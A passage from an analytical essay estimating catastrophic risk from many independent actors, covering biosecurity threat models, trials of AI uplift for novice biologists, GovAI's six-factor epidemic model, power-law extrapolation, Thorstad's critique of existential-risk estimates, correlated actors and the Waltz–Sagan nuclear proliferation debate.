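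Biosecurity specialists still disagree about which kind of actor to worry about. According to *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, another EA Forum post, bioterrorism has been rare and ineffective mostly because the technology was too hard, and most of the risk comes from the many people and groups who would act if it became widely available. Nelson has since argued against focusing on such people. *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, a newsletter article, quotes a piece in which she and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, complain that the field is too focused on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states and terrorist groups. Both sides could be right about different periods, since powerful actors are the likelier culprits as long as an attack requires many steps, but that may change if it comes to require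 fewer.

### Montague's single hard step

Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thinks that the number of weak actors hardly matters, because they cannot find out how a newly designed organism would spread in the real world. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), he estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it.

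Montague argues that an organism's surroundings determine whether it spreads far more than its genes do. Nobody can predict this from the design alone, and a more intelligent machine couldn't either, because the prediction requires data about the world. Any technology also takes many rounds of design and testing, and each change to an organism would require another expensive test. Montague concludes that only a well-resourced actor who intends harm could produce a catastrophe this way, and that accidental development would be almost impossible because the repeated rounds of design have to be deliberate.

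Montague presents his argument as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says held that weak actors, taken together, "represent the bulk of the danger". In their abstract, they conclude instead that the expected culprit is a highly powered actor, and that weak actors overtake powerful ones when the number of steps becomes small. They also found that the hardest step does most to limit actors, the principle Montague relies on. His dispute with them is therefore narrower than he presents it. He adds a claim about which step is hardest and by how much.

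The size of that gap matters a great deal, but Montague doesn't measure it, and the top of his range is a thousand times the bottom. His model also covers only newly designed organisms. He classes the escape of a natural pathogen from a laboratory as a different kind of safety problem, so his model doesn't cover the 1978 epidemic that Sotos blames on a laboratory. He thinks a known disease would be much less dangerous because doctors would recognise it and might already have vaccines, but he doesn't claim it would be harmless.

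In the example with four kinds of actor, one of the five steps could be made so hard that a government has a 1% chance of passing it and an individual has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the other four steps stay the same, expected successes fall from 93 to about 0.7 and governments' share of them rises from 66% to 92%, which supports Montague.

Suppose a new tool makes the four ordinary steps certain for everybody but leaves the hard step as hard as before. Expected successes rise to about 4, and each kind of actor accounts for about a quarter of them. The number of actors matters again, because the weak actors are numerous enough to make up for their tiny individual chances of success.

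The argument depends on whether weak actors have a tiny chance of passing the hard step or no chance at all. If they can never pass it without money they don't have, 100,000 of them are no more dangerous than one, but if luck can sometimes take the place of money, their number matters. Montague believes that anyone who skipped the testing would almost always end up with an organism that isn't really new or doesn't spread, though this is less reassuring when many people might try.

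He still takes some small actors seriously. He argues that states mostly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to fight, so the most relevant threat may be an ideological organisation, such as Aum Shinrikyo, that is large enough to pay for the work and small enough to escape notice.

### Whether AI is lowering the threshold

AI systems could make a catastrophe easier to cause by supplying expertise that an actor would otherwise have to learn or hire. Researchers call the resulting increase in an actor's chance of success *uplift*. They measure it by giving some novices access to AI and others only the internet, then comparing how well the two groups do.

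AI gives novices a large uplift on tasks that people can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had been scored on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, so the novices weren't getting all the help available.

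Results were different in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of this kind, with 153 novices. Four of those who could use AI models from mid-2025 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with five of those who had only the internet (6.6%).

The trial had so few successes that it could have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial this small would have had only slightly more than a one in four chance of detecting it. After seeing the data, the team added an analysis that pooled the separate tasks. It estimated the uplift on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered participants or helped them a great deal.

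The range matters more for a chain of steps than for a single task. Suppose a chain has five laboratory steps, each hard enough to leave room for improvement. An uplift of 1.4 at each step would make success at the whole chain about five times as likely. An uplift of 0.74 would make it less than a quarter as likely, and 2.62 would make it more than 120 times as likely. We can't tell from the best laboratory evidence so far which of these is closest to the truth.

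The weak result has at least two possible explanations. Laboratory work takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain through practice and can't easily get from text, and the AI models may also have given bad advice. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reviewed transcripts of what participants had asked the models. It found that the models had often been wrong, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the same trial with newer models might come out differently.

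Nobody appears to have published such a trial. Better answers in a transcript don't show that a novice could carry them out. Hall's Scientific American article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that professional researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. These researchers already have the practical skills that novices lack.

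Current evidence suggests that AI has made knowledge much easier to get, but its effect on how hard the practical work is remains uncertain. If AI raises each actor's chance of getting the planning right from 20% to 80%, each is four times as likely to complete the whole risk chain, and the total rate rises as much as if N had quadrupled. The increase could still be small in absolute terms if the practical steps stop nearly everyone. Large estimates of the danger usually assume that AI will help with those steps too. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* puts the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker at 0.15%, rising to perhaps 1.0% if AI made many more science graduates capable of both the planning and the laboratory work.

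### How long a new capability stays with a few companies

A company that keeps the weights of a new AI model private can refuse requests, close accounts and look for signs of misuse. Once someone publishes the weights of an equally good model, the cost of using the new ability drops suddenly to little more than the price of computing power.

Open-weight AI models follow the best closed ones after a short delay. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Neither figure measures how far open models trail on laboratory work, and a model that matches another on tests may still be less useful for difficult work.

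A fixed delay also does little to slow the growth of risk. If the total rate doubles every two years, a four-month delay keeps it about 11% lower than it would otherwise be, and a seven-month delay about 18% lower, but the rate still doubles every two years. A delay helps more if defenders use the time well, and how much they can do depends on the danger. Four months is enough to repair many software flaws, but very little time to develop a vaccine and distribute it worldwide.

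## What numbers the evidence supports

Nearly every value of p so far has been an assumption. To estimate p instead of assuming it, researchers can ask how high it could be given that no catastrophe has happened, extrapolate from small attacks to large ones, separately estimate the probability of each thing that would have to go wrong, or survey experts. The resulting estimates differ by factors of hundreds, partly because they are for different events.

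### What the absence of a catastrophe can show

As far as anyone knows, no individual or small group has killed ten million people. Suppose, for illustration, that 30,000 people have been able to do so for the past 40 years, a total of 1.2 million actor-years. If each had a probability p of doing it in any given year, the chance that none of them would have done it is (1 − p)^1,200,000, or about e^(−1,200,000p). That chance is 5% when p is 2.5 in a million, and lower if p is higher, so we can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 2.5 in a million. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If something hasn't happened in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3 ÷ n.

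If p is at its limit of 2.5 in a million a year, 30,000 people would cause 0.075 catastrophes a year, or about one every 13 years. If N grew to three million and p stayed the same, there would be 7.5 a year, so forty years without a catastrophe don't rule out a future in which one happens about every seven weeks.

The limit on p also depends on the guess about N. If only 300 people had been capable over those 40 years, the limit would be 250 in a million. The limit on the total rate is 3 ÷ 40, or 0.075 a year, however many actors there were. A clean record limits the risk the world has faced so far, but it is much weaker evidence about a larger group made up mostly of newcomers.

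The true value of p could be far below the upper limit, so the limit isn't an estimate of p. The value someone should expect depends on what they believed before seeing the record. A person who first treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely would now expect about 0.8 in a million. A person who first treated each tenfold range between one in a trillion and one in a million as equally likely would now expect about 0.05 in a million. With three million actors, the same record would lead the first person to predict 2.5 catastrophes a year and the second to predict about one every seven years.

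More years without a catastrophe would strengthen the evidence only slowly. It would take 300 such years to show with 95% confidence that three million actors cause less than one catastrophe a century.

Extinction raises a further problem, because people can examine the record only if they are alive. A catastrophe that killed ten million would leave more than 99% of the world's population to record it, so the limit works well enough for events of that size. But if half of a hundred planets like Earth wiped themselves out within 40 years, the inhabitants of the other fifty would find no extinction in their past, just like the inhabitants of a perfectly safe planet. Philosophers disagree about whether being alive is some evidence of living in a safe world. If it isn't, the earlier check on Sotos's figures doesn't work, because it used civilisation's survival since 2015 as evidence.

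### Extrapolating from small attacks

There have been enough biological attacks to estimate how often they happen, though they have killed very few people. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses a US risk assessment that listed 24 biocrimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, about one a year of each. The paper assumes one attack a year.

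Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a power law to estimate how likely an attack is to kill billions of people. The chance that an attack kills at least x people is x^(−a). Earlier studies of chemical and biological terrorism had put a at about 0.5, which makes an attack that kills at least ten times as many people about a third as likely. On this curve, about one attack in 71,000 would kill more than five billion people. They assumed that a tenth of such attacks would end in extinction, because society would break down or for some similar reason. At one attack a year, the annual chance of extinction would be about 1.4 in a million.

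On the same curve, about one attack in 3,200 would cause ten million deaths, so the total rate of such attacks would be 0.03% a year. This rate is very sensitive to the curve's exponent.

| Exponent (a) | Attacks that kill at least ten million | Chance of extinction per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 in 630 | 13 in a million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 3,200 | 1.4 in a million |
| 0.6 | 1 in 16,000 | 0.15 in a million |
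| 0.7 | 1 in 79,000 | 0.016 in a million |

Changing the exponent by 0.1 changes the estimated chance of extinction about ninefold. Even with 25 fatal attacks to fit, an exponent of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.1. The deadliest bioterrorist attack on the list, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people, so the estimate assumes that the curve holds over a billionfold increase in deaths, which nothing guarantees. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also cite Aum Shinrikyo's attacks as causing more than a thousand casualties, but most of these were injuries, and a curve fitted partly to injuries will exaggerate deaths.

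The assumption of one attack a year probably makes the estimate too high as well. The formula assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but most of the recorded incidents killed nobody, and many were hoaxes or threats. According to the risk assessment, only one of the 42 terrorist incidents caused any deaths, and the biocrimes caused one death in total. With about one fatal attack every 20 years, the estimated chance of extinction would fall from 1.4 in a million to about 0.07 in a million.

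A similar problem pushes the estimate for war the other way, making it too low. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used an exponent of 0.41 for 97 wars between 1820 and 1997, and estimated the chance of extinction through biological warfare at about 0.5 in a million per year. Their formula implies that one war in 740 kills at least ten million people, which predicts about 0.13 such wars among the 97, but the period included both world wars. The error comes from assuming that the smallest war kills one person. If it kills a thousand instead, the expected number of wars with at least ten million deaths rises to 2.2, close to what happened, and the chance of extinction rises 17-fold, to about 9 in a million per year.

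Millett and Snyder-Beattie present all their figures as rough guesses. They also estimated the same quantity in two other ways, one of which used an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 220 in a million per year, more than 150 times the power-law figure. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered the survey unreliable because nobody had tested whether the participants could make calibrated forecasts.

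Their other estimate started from laboratory accidents. The same US risk assessment put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in American research on potentially pandemic pathogens at between 0.002% and 0.1%. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied by four, assuming that a quarter of such research happens in the United States, which gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". This puts the yearly chance of extinction at 0.016 to 0.8 in a million.

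The laboratory estimate matters more for a catastrophe of ten million deaths than for extinction, because it doesn't need the factor of 10,000. The risk assessment modelled laboratory outbreaks of influenza that killed between 4 million and 80 million people. At the upper end of the estimate's range, the world could expect such a pandemic every 125 years, and at the lower end, about every 6,000 years. Half of that risk comes from accidents, which records of terrorism leave out.

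Extrapolating from past attacks means assuming that future attackers will be as numerous and as capable as past ones. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their models conservative for this reason, because they worry most about technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons. The past frequency of attacks depended on how many actors were capable then and how likely they were to succeed, so it can't show what would happen if either rose tenfold.

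### Multiplying six factors

Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, built a model that does let N change. It covers epidemics caused deliberately by one to five people acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic here means more than 10,000 deaths within three years, a much lower threshold than ten million. The model excludes states and larger groups such as Aum, so GovAI suggests treating its result as a lower limit on the total biological risk from more capable AI.

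The model multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with a given level of training who could afford the equipment
- the share of them who could do the laboratory work
- the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack causes an epidemic
- the average number of deaths in such an epidemic

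The first three factors multiply to N, and the next two to p. The last turns the total rate into expected deaths.

Righetti estimated the factors separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else. He then asked what would change if AI crossed two thresholds. AI crosses the first if, in a randomised trial, it adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who can complete a difficult virology procedure within three months. It crosses the second if a panel of national security specialists rates attack plans that graduates made with AI as "satisfactory", or 7 out of 9. In an earlier study, plans from teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

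The table gives the main values, with today's figure first and the figure after both thresholds second. The last three rows are products of GovAI's point values.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford it | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
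| Would try in a year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks that cause an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Capable actors | 19,500 → 39,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.12% → 0.23% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |
| Share of the total rate | 74% → 21% | 20% → 61% | 7% → 18% |

The totals are about 124,000 capable actors and a 0.16% yearly chance of an epidemic today, and about 1.1 million actors and a 1.1% chance after both thresholds are crossed. GovAI's headline figures, which come from 100,000 random draws from the range of each factor, are close to these. Capable actors rise from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%.

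GovAI's summary table labels the third factor as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the detailed section labels it a success rate, and only that reading gives a total near 89,000. The summary also uses 33% for graduates and everyone else, while the detailed table uses 26%. With 33%, the totals are about 0.17% and 1.4%, and the group with the largest share of the risk still changes from biology PhDs (70%) to science graduates (63%). These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the other factors.

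### Why risk rises less than the number of actors

In GovAI's headline figures, the number of capable actors rises 11-fold but the risk only sevenfold. Most of the newcomers are science graduates and people without a science degree, and Righetti thinks they are less likely to try. Even after AI helps them, a capable graduate is only a fifth as likely to try as a capable biologist, so the newcomers raise N but lower the average p.

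Righetti also assumed that AI makes people in the two larger groups twice as likely to try, because an attack looks more attractive when it is more likely to work. Without that doubling, the table's total would rise only about fourfold, to 0.7%. The assumption is plausible, but no data support the figure of two. Some of Righetti's reviewers thought that raising the willingness to try was too speculative and kept it unchanged.

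The second threshold changes nothing in the table because Righetti assumed that two effects cancel out. Better planning should help people past the practical obstacles, but people who could do the laboratory work only with AI would on average be less skilled and determined than those who could do it unaided. The increase in N therefore comes almost entirely from laboratory success, where the evidence for uplift is also weakest. The 2026 trial with novices suggests that models from mid-2025 hadn't crossed the laboratory threshold.

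The model also predicts many more deaths when ability and willingness rise together than when only one does. Expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rose, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rose, to one in a million. If both rose to these levels, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year.

GovAI also considers a third threshold, at which AI helps discover more dangerous agents. N stays at 981,000, and the chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%. But the average epidemic would kill ten million people instead of 2.5 million, so expected deaths rise from 14,000 a year to 52,000.

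### How good the factors are

The number of people with suitable training is one of the better-supported factors. Righetti started with American degree statistics, removed people who probably couldn't afford the equipment, allowed for skills that fade or go out of date, and scaled the result up to the world. The 90% interval for biology PhDs still spans a factor of ten, from 40,000 to 400,000.

Specialists disagree strongly about who could succeed in the laboratory. Some of the people Righetti interviewed thought even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses. To assess practical obstacles, he used comparisons such as a database of attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In that database, individuals who sought a biological weapon obtained one in 10 of 48 cases. Such databases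 probably miss many failures.

Willingness to try is the factor with the weakest evidence. Righetti found about two people in 30 years who might have switched to an epidemic agent if they could have, which suggests a rate of about 0.01 per million science graduates a year. For comparison, he looked at attempts to assassinate American presidents, which occur at a rate of about 0.1 per million people a year. He set the rate for biology PhDs at 0.3 per million, with an interval from 0.03 to 3. His central estimate is a little under half the rate at which airline pilots seem to crash their aircraft deliberately, if the earlier guess about the number of pilots is right.

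Public records could miss most attempts. About eight incidents involving the poison ricin have become public in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that more than 10 people a year intend to use it. If records of epidemic attempts were incomplete by the same factor of 30, the model's estimate of today's risk would be nearly 5% a year, well above the top of GovAI's interval.

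Dividing the headline risk by the headline number of actors gives an average p of about one in 60 million. That is about 150 times below the limit from the clean record and 60 times below the one in a million that Sotos used. We would expect a clean record if Righetti is right, but also if p were several times higher.

Multiplying several factors can bias an estimate downwards. Someone who succeeds at the laboratory work is probably unusually able, and so more likely than an average person to overcome the next obstacle. An estimator who forgets this will use factors that are too small. Righetti warned his reviewers about this and raised his own figure for practical obstacles to allow for it.

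The headline may also be too low because it is a median. GovAI gives a 90% interval of 0.02% to 1.4% for today's risk and 0.15% to 12.75% after the thresholds. These ranges are skewed toward high values, so the average is well above the median. If the results follow a lognormal curve, as many of the model's inputs do, the average is about 0.35% today and 2.6% after the thresholds. A government estimating the expected number of epidemics needs the average.

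### What reviewers and forecasters thought

Righetti paid six subject specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) to read his reasoning and give their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic was 0.1% a year today (interval 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% after the two thresholds (0.1% to 3.3%). The specialists alone estimated that the number of capable actors would rise from 75,000 to 350,000 and the risk from 0.2% to 0.6%, so for them too, risk rose proportionally less than N.

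The reviewers' medians were close to Righetti's, but they had seen his numbers first, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Some reviewers gave ranges that didn't overlap. One wrote that AI might have a stronger effect in this area than others believed, and another couldn't see AI solving the technical problems for a lone attacker.

For a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a larger group, made up of 46 subject specialists and 22 superforecasters. They answered questions about separate parts of the problem without seeing Righetti's estimates, so their answers are a more independent check on some of his factors. GovAI reports that the medians implied laboratory success rates of about 11% for biology PhDs and 1% for science graduates, compared with Righetti's 20% and 1%. Individual answers varied by several powers of ten, so similar medians do not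 mean that the respondents agreed.

The forecasters also expected most attackers to give up early. By their median estimates, about 35% of people willing to spend a month on an attack would still be trying after three months, 5% after a year and 1% after two years. Together with their estimates of how success improves with time, this implies that most of the graduates who would succeed today are the few who persist for at least a year. To raise N much, AI would have to help people who would otherwise give up within three to six months, which is harder than speeding up those who would have succeeded anyway.

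The forecasters put willingness among biology PhDs at 1 to 100 per million a year, far higher than Righetti did. He suspected that some had misread the question and treated the range as an upper limit. The top of the range looks too high. If 100 in every million capable biologists tried each year, the table's figures would give an epidemic about every two and a half years, and no deliberate epidemic of this kind has happened. The record is consistent with the bottom of the range, 1 per million, which would raise today's risk to about 0.4%.

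For some questions, a median is nearly meaningless. When asked whether a design that could start an epidemic already exists, each group split into one cluster that thought it likely and another that thought it unlikely. Righetti gave those answers little weight and relied instead on private conversations with specialists, which outsiders can't check.

Surveys of this kind have a long history, but there is no good way to test their forecasts. In 2005 a survey for the American senator Richard Lugar found that experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack in the next five years at 50%. We can learn little about catastrophes from that forecast, because an attack that killed one person would count. Catastrophes are also too rare for forecasts of them to build up a track record. Experts using similar models can reach very different answers, as GovAI notes of two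 well-known calculations of the risk of nuclear terrorism.

### The estimates on one scale

The estimates are easier to compare when they refer to the same event. GovAI's model covers epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people, with an average toll of 2.5 million. At most a quarter of such epidemics could kill ten million or more, because otherwise their deaths alone would push the average above 2.5 million. Dividing GovAI's chances by four therefore gives an upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe that large, if its other figures are right.

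| Source of the estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe in 40 years | Ten million deaths | below 7.5% |
| Power law, one fatal attack a year | Ten million deaths | 0.03% |
| Power law, one fatal attack in 20 years | Ten million deaths | 0.002% |
| Accidents and misuse in research | A pandemic | 0.016% to 0.8% |
| GovAI, lone attackers today | Ten million deaths | at most 0.04% |
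| GovAI, lone attackers after two thresholds | Ten million deaths | at most 0.26% |

The power law and GovAI's model give roughly similar estimates for today, but the agreement may be luck, because they use different methods and cover different people. The power law includes terrorist groups as well as individuals, while GovAI's model includes only individuals and very small groups.

The evidence seems to best support a total rate well below 1% a year for lone attackers today, and a severalfold increase is plausible if AI gives many more people the practical skills. A rate of 0.04% is one catastrophe in 2,500 years, and 0.26% is one in 380. At the higher rate, the chance of a catastrophe from lone attackers within 30 years would be 7%.

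These figures also give little support to the idea that lone attackers already account for most of the risk. On the same measure, the risk from laboratory research could be anywhere from much lower to much higher than that from lone attackers, and none of the rows includes a deliberate attack by a state.

### Thorstad's case that the estimates are inflated

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that writers on existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or permanent collapse, have overstated biological dangers far beyond what the evidence supports. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, examines Toby Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The power-law figure of 1.4 in a million a year adds up to about 1 in 9,000 over 80 years, so Ord's estimate is about 300 times higher.

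Thorstad mainly objects that Ord lists worrying facts sceptics already accept, without showing how they lead to 1 in 30. Research is advancing quickly and pathogens have escaped from laboratories, but an escape on the scale of the 1918 influenza wouldn't end civilisation. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists, but one expert on it concluded that in 20 years it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord asks what will happen when a group like Aum can create a pandemic, and Thorstad replies that a question isn't an argument. He also says that Aum did not want to destroy humanity, though other scholars dispute this.

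Thorstad also cites specialists, including Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, whose study of synthetic biology concluded that a bioterrorist would most likely use an imperfect strain and crude methods, and would kill far fewer people than popular scenarios suggest. He takes this to be close to the consensus among experts. He isn't persuaded by lower estimates either, and thinks Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer little credible support even for theirs.

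Thorstad had argued that nobody would expect an existential catastrophe if the COVID-19 pandemic happened 10,000 times. One reader of the post objected that the right comparison is 10,000 different natural pandemics, some far deadlier than COVID-19. Another pointed out that Ord's estimate runs to 2100. That reader argued that amateur biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than it was in 2023, and that nobody could have empirical evidence of this yet.

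The second objection matters more because it shows where the two sides differ. Thorstad thinks an existential catastrophe from almost any particular cause is extremely unlikely to begin with, so anyone who claims a high probability must give a detailed argument for it. Ord's supporters think past experience is a poor starting point for a technology that keeps getting cheaper and more powerful. If we accept Thorstad's starting point, the lack of a detailed argument is a decisive reason to reject Ord's estimate of 1 in 30; otherwise, his criticism shows only that the estimate is a guess, and the true probability could still be much higher than past experience suggests.

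GovAI's report, published two years later, is closer to the kind of argument Thorstad asks for, because it states each step so critics can change it. Its interviews also cast doubt on a consensus, at least about how hard the laboratory work is. But its conclusions are far more modest than Ord's, and it does not estimate the risk of extinction.

Thorstad's objections also apply much less to a catastrophe of ten million deaths. He points out that the US government's risk assessment of dangerous research, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie used, contains no mention of existential risk, and its largest modelled death toll is 80 million. That is reassuring about extinction, but 80 million deaths is eight times the threshold for a catastrophe. If the yearly chance of a pandemic from such research is between 0.016% and 0.8%, the chance of at least one by 2100 is between 1% and 45%.

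## When actors are not independent

We can calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe from a yearly rate only if actors are independent, and they rarely are. A war, an economic collapse or a new ideology can make thousands of people more dangerous in the same year. Scientists who trust the same faulty safety study may all make the same mistake. A *common cause* is anything that changes many actors' probabilities together. If the average p stays the same, the expected number of catastrophes does too, but the chance of a year without one changes.

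Suppose a million actors all have the same p, which is equally likely to be zero or two in a million. The average p is one in a million, so the expected number of catastrophes is one a year. If p is zero, nothing happens. If p is two in a million, the expected number is two a year, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − e^(−2), or 86%. Averaging the two cases gives 43%, compared with 63% if every actor were known to have a p of one in a million.

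| Catastrophes in a year | Everyone's p is 1 in a million | Everyone's p is 0, or everyone's is 2 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 56.8% |
| One | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| Two | 18.4% | 13.5% |
| Three or more | 8.0% | 16.2% |

The common cause makes a year without catastrophes more likely, but it doubles the chance of three or more and raises the chance of five or more from 0.4% to 2.6%. Several catastrophes in one year would probably do more harm than the same number spread over decades, because they would draw on the same hospitals, emergency stocks and aid at once.

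In the extreme case, all million actors act together or not at all. The chance of any catastrophe in a year is then only one in a million, but if one happens, a million happen at once. If actors are instead racing to do something first, so that one acting means the others don't, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises towards the sum of their individual chances.

Among well-meaning actors, a shared error weakens the unilateralist's curse in the same way. If twenty agents all rely on the same imperfect estimate instead of making independent ones, the chance that at least one does the harmful act falls from 97% to 16%, but if one does it, all twenty do.

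When the total rate is low, a mild common cause hardly matters. At an average rate of 0.01 a year, letting everyone's p be either zero or double the average lowers the chance of a catastrophe only from 0.995% to 0.990%. A common cause makes a large difference only if it concentrates nearly all of the risk in a few years. If the rate were 10 in one year out of a thousand and zero in all the others, the average would still be 0.01, but the chance of a catastrophe in any given year would be about 0.1%.

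### Differences between actors and doubt about all of them

Sotos remarks that spreading P around its average always shortens a civilisation's survival. He is right about differences between actors. If half of the million actors have a p of zero and the other half have a p of two in a million, the total rate is certain to be 1. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 63%, less than one part in a million higher than if all the actors had the same p.

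He is wrong about uncertainty that applies to all the actors. In the first example, p had the same two possible values, zero and two in a million, and the same average, but nobody knew which value applied to all the actors. That uncertainty lowered the chance of a catastrophe to 43%. As p rises, the chance of lasting y years, which is about e^(−Npy), falls steeply at first and then flattens. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the chances of survival at two values of p is therefore higher than the chance at the average p.

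The effect can be large. If P for Sotos's 179,765 genetics authors is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 100 million, putting the average into his formula gives a median survival of 7.6 years and about one chance in 9,000 of lasting a century. Applying the formula to each value separately and averaging the survival probabilities gives a median of 19 years and a 42% chance of lasting a century. Almost all of that 42% comes from the case where P is one in 100 million.

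Astronomers face the same problem when they estimate how many other civilisations exist. A 2018 post on the blog Slate Star Codex imagines that God tossed a coin to decide whether to create ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there is an even chance of none, so finding none should not be surprising. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) applies this reasoning to the real scientific uncertainties. It finds that humanity could quite easily be alone in the galaxy, or even in the observable universe, without any other civilisations having been destroyed. It concludes that the lack of any sign of aliens gives no reason for pessimism about human survival.

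*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* also points out that self-destruction would have to be extremely reliable to explain the silence, since even a 99% rate would do little. Sotos's model is open to this objection because the members of a civilisation share its institutions and psychology. By his figures, only one civilisation in 10^24 survives for 80 medians. But if one civilisation in a hundred had a P a thousand times lower than the rest, about 95% of those safer civilisations would survive that long, so roughly one in a hundred of all civilisations would.

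Shared doubt about p also means that each year's outcome changes the risk estimate for the next, which it would not do if everyone's p were known. In the example of the million actors, a year without a catastrophe would lower the chance that p is two in a million from 50% to 12%, and the expected number of catastrophes in the following year from 1 to 0.24. One catastrophe would prove that p is two in a million and raise the expected number to 2.

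This depends on the common cause being permanent. If p is fixed for good, half the possible worlds never have a catastrophe. If the cause is something like political unrest, which might start or stop each year with equal odds, a year without a catastrophe gives no information about the next year's risk. The median wait is then 1.2 years, only about half a year longer than the 0.7 years for independent actors.

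### Whether more nuclear states mean fewer wars

Adding an actor can also change how the existing actors behave, so p depends on N. Scholars have long debated this effect for nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz rejected the common view that each new nuclear state adds some chance of nuclear war and "more is therefore worse".

Waltz starts from the idea that states have no government above them and must provide for their own security. War becomes less likely as the damage a state expects to suffer rises compared with what it could gain, and nuclear retaliation makes that damage enormous. Leaders can misjudge a conventional war, as Britain and France did when they expected an easy victory over Russia in the 1850s, but it is hard to misjudge what a few warheads would do to a city. A state that can retaliate also has less need to conquer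 territory to be safe.

Waltz also answered the worry that new nuclear states would be less responsible. He argued that unstable governments rarely manage the long, expensive programmes that the weapons require, and that rulers with a reputation for irrationality, such as Idi Amin in Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya, became cautious when punishment might have cost them power. He found it odd that people who had seen the existing nuclear states avoid war expected new ones to behave differently. But he preferred a slow spread, which would give states time to learn to live with the weapons, to either no spread or a rapid one.

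More nuclear states mean a lower total rate only if p falls by a larger factor than N rises. When the number of nuclear states went from two to nine, p for each state had to fall below two ninths of its earlier value to reduce the total. Waltz doesn't try to show this, because he is mainly concerned with war of any kind. He accepts that somebody might use the weapons, but says that if relatively weak states did, "the world will not end". A war that fell far short of ending the world could still kill ten million people.

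Waltz's best-known critic is Scott Sagan of Stanford University. In their book-length debate, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz summarises his position as "more may be better" and Sagan summarises his as "more will be worse". Sagan expects accidents, miscalculation and the biases of military organisations to make something go badly wrong. Deterrence influences a leader's decision to attack, but leaders depend on thousands of people who follow routines and sometimes make mistakes. Woods (2002) writes in *Reflections on nuclear optimism* that critics think such routines make perfect restraint impossible.

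Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Waltz and Sagan an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. This applies the basic argument about many actors to states, but it leaves out the wars that would have happened without the weapons. If nuclear deterrence prevented a war that would have killed fifty million people, one accident that killed ten million wouldn't prove Waltz wrong.

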